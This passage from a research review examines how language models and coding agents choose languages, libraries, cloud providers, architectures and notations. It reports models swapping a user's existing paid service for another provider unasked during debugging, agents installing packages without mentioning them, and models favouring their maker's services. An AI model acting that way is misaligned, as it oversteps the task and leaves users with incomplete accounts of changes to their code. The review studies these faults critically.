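Twist and colleagues then asked the same models to "list, in order" the best languages or libraries for each project, to compare what the models recommended with what they had used. The top recommendation was also the most used language in only 7 of the 40 language pairs. For the trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and the eighth ranked Rust first. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked Python fifth, behind C++, Rust, Go and Java, but wrote all 100 of its responses in Python.

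To compare whole rankings, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Without ties, the coefficient is

*τ* = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's *τ* is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. The study uses *τ*_b, which adjusts for ties. To calculate it, take the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings.

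GPT-4o-mini's answers for the web server show how this works. Its combined recommendation listed twelve languages:

Go, Rust, JavaScript, C++, Java, C#, Elixir, Python, PHP, Kotlin, Ruby, Scala

In its code, the model used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%, with some responses using more than one language. The other nine languages tie for last place in the usage ranking. Twelve languages make 66 pairs, and 36 of these are ties between two unused languages. Of the remaining 30 pairs, 22 agree and 8 disagree, so

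*τ*_b = (22 − 8) / √(66 × 30) ≈ 0.31

A coefficient of 0.31 suggests mild agreement, although the model used its top recommendation in only 2% of responses. This is because 21 of the 22 agreeing pairs consist of a language the model used and one it never used. With so many ties, a coefficient of this size could also easily arise by chance.

The correlation measure can also miss agreement. All eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first among libraries for the database project and used it in at least 99% of responses. Despite this almost perfect agreement on the choice that matters, the study found no statistically significant correlation for that project, because the models hardly used any other library and there was little use data to compare with the rest of the ranking. For the web server, seven of the eight models used their top recommendation most often, again without a significant correlation.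 The study reports significant correlations for 9 of the 40 library pairs, between 0.41 and 0.73, and for none of the language pairs. The share of first choices that match is a clearer measure, and it shows that the models contradicted themselves badly on languages and much less on libraries.

The models ranked faster languages above Python when asked, but still wrote Python. This looks more like a habit in writing code than a misjudgment of which language suits the task, because a model that overrated Python would also recommend it. Asking two of the models to rank the languages before writing code made their choices match their rankings much more closely, while changing the sampling temperature had little effect.

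A more charitable explanation is that the two requests differ. A human consultant might recommend C++ for a finished trading platform but write a prototype in Python. The study recorded the language of each response but not whether the model presented its code as a prototype. A model may also make fewer errors in Python, which would help the user, though only a little if the platform then runs too slowly.

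*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a related inconsistency in 13 models. Each model saw two solutions to a Python task, first as descriptions and then as code. The models often preferred one solution when they read the descriptions and the other when they read the code. The more consistent models often favoured an option because of its position, so swapping the order changed their preference. The test covers judging code, not writing it, but it is another reason to distrust a single answer about what a model prefers.

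### Do newer models still default to Python?

All eight models are now old, but Twist and colleagues think later models are unlikely to behave differently unless training and evaluation change. They argue that results were similar across companies probably because of shared training sources and benchmarks centred on Python.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models, and its results are mixed. It gave nine models working programs with their documentation and asked them to rebuild the programs without seeing the source code. The models worked as coding agents and could use any language. The 200 original programs were nearly all written in Rust, Go, C or C++.

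Python was still the most common choice, at 36% of 1,800 attempts, followed by Rust at 25% and Go at 20%. At least some newer models readily write Rust, so it is no longer generally true that language models default to Python.

ProgramBench isn't a direct repeat, because a working program and its documentation give a model many more clues than a one-sentence request. Its tests also compare only what the programs do, not their speed or memory use, so they can't show that Python was a mistake. In a second run, Yang and colleagues required each model to avoid the original program's language. Python use rose to 51%, and scores improved by 4.2% for all three GPT models but fell for the two Claude Opus models. On these tests, some models had been avoiding Python when using it would have raised their scores. The researchers suggest that models may not reliably identify which language suits both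 the task and their own abilities.

### Cloud and service providers

A choice of online service can be harder to reverse than a choice of library, because it involves accounts, bills and contracts. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested these choices in 30 kinds of job, such as speech recognition, translation and payment processing. For each job they found at least five services from different providers, including free libraries and paid cloud services. They wrote 17,014 prompts and collected 591,083 usable responses from seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

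Some prompts asked for new code. To measure how unevenly a model used the providers, the researchers calculated the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of providers that appeared in any model's answers for the job, and *x*ᵢ is how often the model used provider *i*, with providers ordered from least to most used. Equal use gives 0, and using a single provider gives (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The median was 0.80, the same score a model would get if it divided its choices equally between two of ten providers.

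Speech recognition had the most uneven results, with an average of 0.91. More than 78% of the code for it used Google's service, rising to 98.6% for DeepSeek-V2.5. Across the 15 jobs that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support, most models favoured Amazon most often, followed by Google, and rarely favoured Microsoft.

These scores show strong defaults, but a high Gini index isn't evidence of a mistake. The index measures how far the model's choices are from equal use of every provider, and there is no reason to want equal use if one provider is cheaper or easier to set up. The researchers did not judge which service best suited each request or run the generated code.

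Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to rank the providers for each job, and compared the rankings with the providers the models used in their code. Rankings and usage had a significant positive correlation in only 8.1% of cases. Across the 30 jobs, GPT-3.5-turbo ranked 18 different providers first, but only 11 different providers were the most used in its code for any job.

### Replacing a service the user already has

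The remaining prompts contained code that already used a particular service. The user asked the model to fix a bug, translate the code into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove useless lines. The existing code settles the choice of provider, so replacing the service without being asked is much more clearly an error.

The models replaced the service in 11,582 responses, or 2% of the total. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most replacements happened during debugging and translation. When the user asked for tests or a new feature, the rate was 0.3%, probably because a model can do these tasks by adding code without rewriting existing code.

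In one case, a program that used IBM's translation service failed because one line was missing. When asked to debug it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the program to use Google's translation and speech recognition. In another, a customer-service program used Microsoft's Azure service to read answers aloud, and the user asked to add live translation. GPT-3.5-turbo returned code that used Google's translation service and left out the Azure speech code. A developer who pays for Azure would have to restore the speech code or take on a second provider.

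Some replacements are not clearly harmful. One user asked GPT-4o to remove useless lines from a program that shrank image files. The program called Google's cloud service to calculate a quality setting, and GPT-4o replaced that call with a fixed setting and an ordinary Python library. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation of the user's intent, which it probably is, but the new program is simpler and does not incur cloud charges.

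People often miss such changes. In a study of 50 people with research or development experience, participants voted 87% of the time to accept responses in which a model had replaced the service. After the researchers pointed out one replacement, 66% of participants called it unnecessary.

### Why provider preferences need not come from popularity

The models' use of Microsoft's Azure was far below its market share. Zhang and colleagues cite a report in which Amazon has 32% of the cloud market and Azure 23%. In code for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon more than 30% of the time and Azure 2%. A preference for what is common in public code could still produce this result. Market share is a poor guide to how often a provider appears in training text, because large companies may run a great deal on Azure without publishing any code.

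The replacements are harder to explain by popularity of either kind. Google was the most common new provider, at 14.9% of replacements, while Amazon accounted for only 2.1%, even though the models often favoured Amazon in new code. The researchers found no significant relation between the providers that models chose for new code and those they switched to. A single bias towards popular providers should have produced similar patterns in both. Convenience may explain some replacements. The IBM program needed an account key, and the Google version that replaced it has no place for one, so a tendency towards code with less setup would lead to that switch.

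A company's model may also favour the company's own services. In the 15 jobs that all three large providers support, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google makes, preferred Google's services in 8, more than any other model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this directly. They chose 20 jobs for which several cloud companies offer comparable services and gave them to ten models linked to one of those companies. Three models without such a link, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. The measure of bias is

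share of a model's choices that go to its own company − share of the controls' choices that go to that company

The controls should also favour popular services, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of popularity. Six of the ten models still favoured their own company's services by a statistically significant margin. The largest difference was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by 12.2 points for Amazon's Nova Pro. For a messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's.

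The differences grew when the models worked as coding agents and built projects of ten files. Gemini 2.5 Flash's difference rose to 39.2 points. When its first file used a Google service, about 90% of its choices in later, unrelated files were also Google services. The difference for GPT-5.4 Mini, which the researchers link to Microsoft because of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, reached 18.2 points.

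Catal and colleagues don't claim that any company intended this. A company may train its model on more of its own documentation. Its services would then be favoured because they appear often in the training text, but that frequency would reflect the company's data and not popularity among developers. The controls also can't remove every difference, since the competing services vary in maturity and documentation. Still, a researcher who finds that Gemini favours Google's cloud should not count all of the preference as popularity bias.

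### Outdated library functions

It is much easier to establish which option fits best among functions within one library. Maintainers often deprecate a function, meaning they advise against using it and usually plan to remove it, and their documentation names the replacement. For example, SciPy, a scientific library for Python, removed its top-level `histogram` function, and its maintainers told users to call NumPy's version directly. A program that still calls the old function fails on the new release, even if the function is common in public code.

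Old functions remain common there because developers are slow to replace them. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites research in which developers eventually replaced only 22% of the uses of deprecated functions in their code. Training data drawn from this code therefore contains many more examples of the old function than of the new one. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier test in which deprecated functions made up 37.4% of the functions GPT-3.5 predicted.

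Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested whether telling a model about a library change is enough for it to write working code. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from releases after December 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Of these, 45 deprecated or removed a function that had a named replacement, 128 changed a function's name, inputs or outputs, and 97 added a new function. They described each change in the prompt and asked 11 models for a working example.

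With only the short description, the models followed the change in 74.6% of answers, and 42.6% of those answers ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised that success rate to 66.4%. The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, so current models may do much better.

Reverting to old code explains only some of these failures, and many others came from difficulty with unfamiliar code. When a model did not follow the change, it most often left the function out altogether (42.1% of such failures). In 16.4%, it used the old function even after a direct correction. Most of the programs that followed the change but did not run failed because the model used the function incorrectly, for instance by giving it the wrong inputs.

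A model's output is easier to correct than the model itself. One method, ReplaceAPI, detects deprecated functions as the model writes code, inserts the replacements and lets the model continue. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this leaves the outdated knowledge in the model, so ReplaceAPI needs an up-to-date list of replacements for every library it covers.

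The newest function can also be the wrong choice, because a project may depend on an older release. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models write code for a stated version of a library. One task called for a mathematical function that newer versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, include in a module called `torch.special`. Code for earlier versions has to use SciPy's equivalent. A coding assistant failed the task even though it could search the web.

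## Advice on architecture, design patterns and notations

Researchers can test a choice of library by counting what the code loads. Architectural advice is harder to test, because somebody first has to judge which architecture a project needs. Copei, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Choose the Right Stack*, reused four cases from an earlier study of ten software engineers, which let them compare six models with human experts. The cases were:

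- a web shop for a florist with several stores in one town of about 90,000 people and no plans to sell beyond it
- a worldwide streaming platform for films and series, built by a large engineering team
- email, document, travel and holiday administration for a corporate group that wants to use its hardware more cheaply
- a chat and video-conference tool for businesses, built by a medium-sized company

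The researchers consider a monolith the right choice for the florist and microservices the right choice for the streaming platform. For the other two cases they accept a monolith, microservices or a client-server system, in which programs on users' devices send requests to a central server. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large, Codestral and Qwen2.5-VL, all from early 2025 or earlier.

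### Plain and engineered prompts

The first experiment compared two prompts. In the plain prompt, a student and junior developer asked "what tools, pattern designs I should use, maybe?" In the engineered prompt, a software architect told the model to choose one of the three styles and then suggest architectural patterns, which are reusable arrangements of a system's larger parts. An API gateway, for example, gives outside programs a single entry point to many services. Each model answered each prompt ten times per case, for a total of 480 answers.

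The researchers rated each model from 1 to 3 on how reasonable its answers were, how consistent they were across the ten runs, and whether they contained architectural patterns or smaller-scale design patterns. Across both prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15 of 18 points and the others 12 or 13. The engineered prompt changed the kind of pattern suggested, but not any model's rating for reasonableness. GPT-4o repeatedly named design patterns such as Singleton under the plain prompt, but suggested microservices, API gateways and containerization (packaging each program with everything it needs to run) under the engineered one.

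These ratings provide little evidence about popularity bias. The reasonableness rating combines how thorough a model's justification is with how well its solution suits the case, so a middling score could reflect a good choice with thin reasons or a poor choice with detailed ones.

### How CAPI works

The second experiment used CAPI (Comprehensive Architecture Pattern Integration), a decision tree that members of the same team had developed for web-scale and distributed systems. A person works through it in four steps:

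1. Choose the overall style: monolithic, client-server or microservices.
2. Answer the questions for that style, most of them with yes or no. Each answer determines the next question.
3. At the end of each branch, answer a question that checks whether the project really needs the pattern.
4. Collect the patterns from all the branches that passed this check.

One branch consists of three questions asked in order. It adds two patterns to the list if the project has several services that must be reachable, those services need to communicate with each other, and the company does not already have a network service that distributes addresses. The patterns are a service registry, which records where each service is running, and service discovery, which lets one service look up another.

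In the experiment, each model answered the questions in place of a person, once per case. The researchers repeated a question whenever the answer was not one of the permitted options.

CAPI does not help with the first step, choosing a style. All its questions about the project come after the user has chosen one, so a model that picks the wrong style still gets careful guidance on building an unsuitable system.

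### Microservices for a florist

The models chose microservices in 22 of the 24 runs. The table compares their choices with those of the ten engineers.

| Case | Reference style | Engineers choosing microservices | Models choosing microservices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florist's web shop | Monolith | 1 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Streaming platform | Microservices | 8 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Company administration | Open | 7 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
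| Business chat tool | Open | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

The models' clearest mistake was on the florist's shop. Like the room-booking tool, it has a small, local group of users and little need to scale its parts separately. Only DeepSeek-R1 chose the reference answer, a monolith, and GPT-4o chose client-server. Only two of the ten engineers chose a monolith, while seven chose client-server, but these styles overlap because a shop built as one program still serves customers' browsers. Nine of the engineers avoided microservices.

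No single architectural style is correct for the chat tool, so choosing microservices isn't an error in itself. But all six models chose microservices, which seven of ten engineers rejected. Across the four cases, the engineers chose microservices 19 times out of 40 and adapted their choice to the project much more than the models did.

### How close the patterns came to the experts'

To score the patterns, Copei and colleagues sorted them for each case into those that a good design must include, could include and must not include. A list's distance from the ideal is then

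distance = required patterns missing + 0.5 × optional patterns included + 1.5 × unsuitable patterns included

A list that leaves out two required patterns and adds two unsuitable ones has a distance of 2 + 3 = 5. Unsuitable patterns carry the largest penalty because they can make a system more complex, which can do more harm than leaving out a required pattern.

The researchers compared each model only with the engineers who had chosen the same style. Of the models' 24 lists, 6 were closer to the ideal than the engineers' average, 3 were equally close and 15 were further away. The average distance was 10.8 for the models and 9.0 for the matching engineers. The abstract's claim that the models approach human-expert performance is fair for how they chose patterns after the style was settled.

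Comparing models only with engineers who chose the same style hides the effect of choosing the wrong style. For the florist, this method compares four models with the only engineer who also chose microservices, whose distance was 7.5. The seven engineers who chose client-server averaged 4. The average for all ten engineers is about 5.0, against 7.4 for the six models.

The distance is also an imperfect measure of fit. Qwen got the best score in the experiment, a distance of 2, for the florist, even though it had chosen microservices. It recommended only six patterns, few of which can have been unsuitable. The researchers acknowledge that their lists of desirable patterns aren't objective and reflect how they would build the systems themselves.

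According to the abstract, models also tend to suggest too many patterns. In 14 of the 24 runs, the list was longer than the matching engineers' average. Mistral's answers led to 34 patterns for the florist and 35 for each of the other cases, so a shop in one town got nearly as many patterns as a worldwide streaming platform. In the formula from the first section, that looks like a small *a* (a weak response to fit), whatever the value of *b*. Part of the excess comes from CAPI itself, because its microservices branch contains more questions and leads to more patterns. DeepSeek-R1 made the opposite mistake on the streaming platform, with 14 patterns where the engineers averaged 32, and its distance of 26 was the worst of all.

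### Why the models may have chosen microservices

Copei and colleagues suggest that strong hype in recent years may have made microservices more common in training text. This is plausible, but they did not examine any, and their prompts may also have contributed to the result.

The engineered prompt and the CAPI prompt both gave three examples of patterns: containerization, automated testing and release, and "Backend for Frontends", in which each kind of user interface has its own server component. Teams use Backend for Frontends mainly with microservices. Microservices also came last in every list of styles, and the order of options often affects models' answers.

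In the third experiment, the models had to choose tools from a catalogue of software for cloud systems, and they picked microservices in 23 of 24 runs. GPT-4o, which had chosen client-server for the florist, switched to microservices, which is another hint about the cause of the preference. Repeating the test without the examples and with the styles in random order would show how much of the preference remains. The results show that the models strongly favour microservices under these prompts, and that this default is harmful for the florist, but they don't establish its cause.

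*Generative AI for Software Architecture* (Esposito, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 46 academic and industry works, describes a version of Llama 2 that other researchers trained to suggest architectural patterns from requirements. The model suggested the right pattern for 70% of its test set. To detect popularity bias, one would have to know, besides its accuracy, whether its wrong answers leaned towards the more popular patterns.

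### Studies that ask for microservices

In several studies, models design microservices on request. The results can show how a model builds microservices after somebody else has decided to use them, but they aren't evidence that models favour microservices. The probabilities in the choice formula always add up to 1, so if microservices are the only option, their probability is 1 whatever *a* and *b* are.

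Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, gave OpenAI's o3 model the written requirements of two small systems, an online bookstore and a veterinary clinic. For each system, the model produced one design from the requirements alone and another after seeing a worked example from a different system. The researchers compared the designs with existing open-source versions of the two systems, each of which has seven services.

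| | Without an example | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| Services found, of 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Extra services | 3 | 1 |
| Links between services found, of 38 | 32 | 36 |
| Extra links | 34 | 14 |

Without an example, more than half of the 66 links that o3 proposed had no counterpart in the existing systems. Precision, the share of proposed links that match, was therefore 32/66, or 0.48. Recall, the share of existing links that the model found, was 32/38, or 0.84. The usual combined score is

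F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.61 here and 0.82 for the designs made with an example. An extra link isn't necessarily wrong, because the existing versions are only one way to build each system.

Six experienced architects then rated the designs from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. They gave the designs made without an example 2.0 for plausibility on both systems, compared with 4.5 for those made with one. One architect complained that "most microservices are coupled with each other", and such coupling removes much of the reason for splitting a system.

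This is good evidence that o3 made its designs too complicated when it had no example to follow, although it comes from one run per system and prompt. It doesn't show that microservices were the wrong style, because the plausibility rating measured how credible a design was as a microservice solution. An architect who thought the bookstore should be a monolith had no way to say so in the ratings.

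In *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models*, Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to turn written descriptions of two modular monoliths into microservices. The models had no option to recommend leaving either system as it was, which might have been the best advice.

Without an example, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both proposed 7.5 services on average. With one, the average rose to 11 for OpenAI and 11.5 for DeepSeek. Communication density, the number of links divided by the largest possible number, fell from above 0.5 to about 0.12. The example affected the designs much more than the choice of company did. Pereira and colleagues deliberately do not judge quality. More services can mean a cleaner division of work or needless splitting. Some services had no links, which may be a sign of needless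 splitting.

Comparisons between prompts also need care. *Structural Validation of LLM-Generated Microservice Decompositions Using Source-Code Dependencies* (2026) examines designs that divide an existing program's classes among services. The researchers could match more classes to a service with some prompts than with others, and some apparent improvements in the design may come from this difference.

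### A design pattern that no task needed

Design patterns apply at a smaller scale than architecture, within the code of one program. In *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026) tested 13 models on Singleton, one of the best-known patterns, using 164 short Java exercises, none of which needs a Singleton.

Each program got a score for how many of three features its main class had: a private constructor, so that other code can't create further objects; a private, shared field that holds the single object; and a public method through which other code reaches it. A score of 100 means that all three were present. (The formula printed in the paper counts missing features, but the results make sense only if the score counts features that are present.)

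When the prompt asked only for a Java solution, all 13 models had an average score of 0 for using the Singleton pattern, across 2,132 programs in total. The models therefore did not add this famous pattern by habit. When the prompt told them to use it, nine models scored above 90, with up to ten attempts per task.

The zero result is only weak evidence against a general tendency to insert popular patterns, because the exercises are small puzzles with almost no occasion for a Singleton. A model might still add one needlessly to a larger program that manages settings or database connections. The high scores show that the models followed instructions. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge that they encouraged the models to add a redundant pattern and did not evaluate whether its use was appropriate.

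Following the instruction sometimes broke the code. The share of programs from DeepSeek Coder v2 that passed their tests fell from 61% to 35%. For GPT-4o mini the share rose from 4% to 60%, but this gain should not be attributed to the pattern. The initial 4% is implausibly low for that model on easy exercises, so there was probably a problem with the format of its answers. The Singleton prompt supplied an empty class to fill in, which may have fixed that problem.

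Models may favour Singleton more when they discuss code than when they write it. In the study by Copei and colleagues, GPT-4o repeatedly named it in reply to the plain prompt. Kjellberg and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which models often mislabelled other patterns as Singleton. Its researchers attributed the errors to structures the patterns share, so the name's familiarity need not be the cause. The plain prompt also asked for patterns, which made some pattern names almost inevitable. Still, the contrast resembles the one for programming languages, where the same models recommended C++ and wrote Python.

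### Too much abstraction or too little

Developers often complain that models write more structure than a task needs. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes an AI programming assistant, says that models tend to over-engineer solutions with unnecessary abstractions and helper classes, and gives this as the reason for a rule in the assistant's instructions. The claim reflects the developers' experience rather than a measurement.

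*I Made Claude Use Design Patterns and It Wrote 11x More Code*, an informal, undated test by the blogger Hussey, shows how much unneeded patterns can lengthen a model's output. A version of Claude Sonnet solved ten small problems under two sets of instructions. The first called for the most direct solution possible. The second required the model to use established patterns "where applicable", create "proper abstractions, interfaces, and base classes" and rigorously follow a well-known set of design principles. The model produced 2,581 tokens in total under the first set and 29,344 under the second, about 11 times as many.

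The extreme case was reversing a piece of text, which takes one short line in Python. The direct answer used 58 tokens. The other used 2,023 and had separate classes for choosing a method of reversal, checking the text and running the service. The ratio was smallest for a shopping cart, at 5 to 1, perhaps because that problem has more structure to begin with.

This test doesn't show that Claude prefers patterns, because both sets of instructions pushed it in one direction and there was no neutral version. It does raise a doubt about the model's judgment, since "where applicable" allowed it to use no pattern for a one-line task, but the instruction to create interfaces and base classes greatly limited that freedom.

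*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026), a larger study, found the opposite fault. It compared student projects with projects by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All were Java versions of the board game Kalah, an assignment from a postgraduate course on maintainable software. The researchers kept only projects that passed all 19 tests. Of these, students wrote 93 in 2021, before AI coding assistants were common, and 57 in 2024. Each model made 90 attempts with each of three prompts, which gave no design advice, one general sentence of advice, or detailed advice.

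The rules of Kalah contain six concepts that could each have a class: the board, the game, the player, the pit, and two kinds of pit, the house and the store. Even with detailed advice, the models represented a median of two or three of these, compared with five for the 2021 students and four for the 2024 students. The house had its own class in 78% of the 2021 student projects, 19% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and none of those by GPT-5.4.

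The effect was strongest without design advice, when a typical Gemini 3.1 Pro project had all its code, about 108 lines, in a single class. With detailed advice, the median rose to four classes and 159 lines.

Zhang and colleagues call this oversimplification, because missing concepts make a program harder to understand and extend. That criticism is debatable for a 108-line game that nobody plans to extend. The students also had a reason to write more classes than the game needs, since their course was about maintainability. Still, the study shows that recent models don't automatically add unnecessary classes to a small program.

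Models did not add needless structure to the board game, as they should have if they had a general bias toward complexity. This makes it more likely that the florist example reflects a bias toward microservices in particular, whether from training text or from the prompts. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and the Kalah tests covered only one small program.

### Which notations researchers test

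Three claims about modelling notations are easy to confuse: that researchers mostly test popular notations, that models write popular notations more correctly, and that models recommend popular notations where others would suit better. Only the third would be popularity bias in a model, and the evidence for the three differs greatly.

There is good evidence that researchers concentrate on UML. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 46 works, about three quarters of which reported no notation. UML appeared in 8 works, which is only 17% of the total but most of the 11 that named a notation or another way of recording architecture. C4, which describes a system at four levels of detail, appeared in one work, as did SysML, a language for engineered systems that can include hardware as well as software.

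Later reviews can reinforce this focus. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026) covers UML and entity-relationship diagrams, which show how data is organised. It leaves out SysML and BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation) on the grounds that separate research communities study them.

The text languages that models use to write diagrams show a similar concentration. PlantUML and Mermaid both turn a text description into a diagram. *Automated Feedback on Student-Generated UML and ER Diagrams Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of 13,000 public code projects in which PlantUML was the most used text-based tool for UML. *MermaidSeqBench* (2025) reports that research on generated diagrams also typically uses PlantUML, and that its authors knew of no earlier benchmark for Mermaid sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between parts of a system.

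These figures reflect the researchers' choices of notation. Most such studies name the notation in the prompt, so a hundred papers about UML would not show that a model prefers it.

### Whether models write common notations more correctly

The best supporting evidence comes from SysML v2, a recent redesign of SysML with a new textual notation. *SysTemp* (2025) found only two public sources of SysML v2 models, with fewer than 150 examples between them. It also reports that even the latest language models at the time struggled to write SysML v2 reliably.

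The errors models make in SysML v2 are consistent with a shortage of training examples. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) reports that models asked directly for SysML v2 often produce text that looks right but fails validation, because it contains syntax from the older SysML v1 or keywords that don't exist. Using the older syntax resembles using outdated library functions. The paper also cites SysMBench, a set of 151 design tasks on which leading models had low pass rates for complex systems, and attributes those low rates to scarce training data.

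Models have much less trouble with PlantUML. In *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams* (2025), the drawing software accepted nearly all the PlantUML that the tested models wrote, with no significant difference between models. But even a common notation has difficult parts. In *Code2UML* (2026), which tested seven types of diagram for 12 projects in four programming languages, the validity of the PlantUML depended mainly on the type of diagram. One recurring error was using `continue`, which is a command in many programming languages but doesn't work in PlantUML's activity diagrams.

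These results suggest that models write PlantUML more reliably than SysML v2. They can't show how much of the gap comes from popularity, because the studies used different models and tasks, and adding methods to a class diagram is easier than describing a whole engineered system in a strict new language.

*What is the Best Process Model Representation?* (Brissard, Cuppens and Zouaq, 2025) compares notations directly and points in another direction. The study collected 55 written descriptions of business processes and tested nine ways of representing them, including standard BPMN, Mermaid and several formats that other researchers had invented for use with language models. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the processes in each format. Its prompts all had the same structure and included formatting rules and an example.

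To score an answer, the researchers matched its elements, such as tasks and decisions, with those of a reference process. They treated two labels as equivalent if a separate language model rated their meanings as similar enough. The score was then

similarity = 2 × matched elements / (elements in the answer + elements in the reference)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if nothing matches. The best format was "BPMN text", a compact custom format from an earlier research system. It must be far rarer in training text than standard BPMN, so familiarity was not decisive here. The rules and the example in the prompt may have taught the model enough to use it.

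The comparison was limited to one model, and formats of this kind can't represent about two thirds of the collected processes, so the winning score may partly reflect simpler cases. Length also matters, because the reference processes averaged 4,231 tokens in standard BPMN, much of it describing where to draw each shape, while the custom format needs only about a tenth as much text.

Brissard and colleagues also graded the formats from 1 to 5 on six practical qualities, including compactness, readability and how easily software can draw the diagram. Mermaid had the highest average, 4.00, compared with 3.33 for standard BPMN and 2.67 for BPMN text. The format a model writes most accurately may therefore be a poor format for people to work with.

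When a company needs BPMN but a model writes another format better, software can sometimes translate between the two. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BPMN Assistant, a tool in which the model works on a process in JSON, a very common format for structured data. This approach was effective for creating processes and especially for changing them.

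### Whether models recommend the wrong notation

None of these studies tests which notation models recommend for a project, so they offer no direct evidence that models recommend UML, PlantUML or Mermaid where something else would suit better. They also do not test ArchiMate, a notation for showing how an organisation's business, software and hardware fit together, so they do not show how well models write it.

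Recommending the popular choice is clearly an error only when the project's needs rule it out. Suppose an insurer wants software to run its claims process directly from a diagram. Standard BPMN can support this and Mermaid can't, so a model that recommended Mermaid would have ignored a stated need. If the insurer wanted only a sketch for new employees, Mermaid could easily be the better choice.

How accurately a model writes a notation is also part of how well that notation suits a team. Recommending PlantUML over SysML v2 could be sound advice for a team that expects a model to write and update its diagrams, even if the model writes PlantUML better only because its training data contained more of it. The same recommendation would be much harder to defend for an engineering company that needs SysML v2 to exchange designs with its suppliers and employs people who can write it.

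## What coding agents choose in test and real projects

A developer who asks a coding agent to add email to an application may never see a list of options. The agent reads the project, perhaps searches the web, picks an email service, downloads a package, writes the code and runs it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked for a login system and installs passlib, a Python library for handling passwords, without mentioning it in its reply. The developer learns about the library only by reading the changed code.

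Coding agents often follow choices already made in a project. Ong quotes instructions for Claude Code that tell it to use a project's existing libraries and never to assume that a well-known library is available. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents that extended a project followed its existing conventions in 359 of 360 trials, even though these were the opposite of the agents' own defaults. An agent's defaults therefore show mainly where a project lacks something, such as a database or a way to take payments, so researchers who want to observe these defaults build test projects with such gaps.

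An agent's environment can also limit its choices. Ong reports that Codex's cloud environment came with several languages installed, including TypeScript and Python, and had no network access while the agent worked. An agent that can't download a package has to use what is already installed or write the code itself.

### Invented companies and a simulated user

The largest test with such projects comes from Armature, a company that "sells growth services to dev tools" and studies how to get coding agents to pick products. Its *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) covers 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and the AI code editor Cursor.

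Armature first collected statistics on thousands of public projects, such as languages, outside services and team sizes. Coding agents then wrote 75 repositories (project folders with their history) in 10 languages to match these statistics, using invented company names. In some versions, Armature removed a service so that the agent under test had to choose one. A typical task was to email every invoice to the customer. The wording of each task imitated one of four kinds of user, from a beginner who describes only the problem to an engineer at a large company who lists legal and purchasing constraints.

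This design leaves the choice open, which real projects seldom do. But code written by agents may be more conventional than a real company's code, and working in such code may make an agent more likely to choose conventionally.

A separate model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, played the user. It asked the agent to study the project and recommend a service, then accepted the top recommendation or told the agent to pick the best one and install it. Armature added this step because agents that had to start work without asking questions tended to build everything themselves, because they could not get permission to use an outside service. With the simulated user, agents also chose market leaders and the cloud platforms' own services less often. For file storage, they started to choose Cloudflare R2 in sessions where they had always used Amazon S3 before.

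The projects had the same requirements with and without the simulated user, but testing only without one would have shown a stronger preference for Amazon. Asking for a recommendation first may lead a model to compare alternatives it would otherwise skip. Twist and colleagues saw something similar when two models ranked programming languages before writing code. However, the simulated user is more compliant than many real users, who might object to a price or prefer a supplier they already pay.

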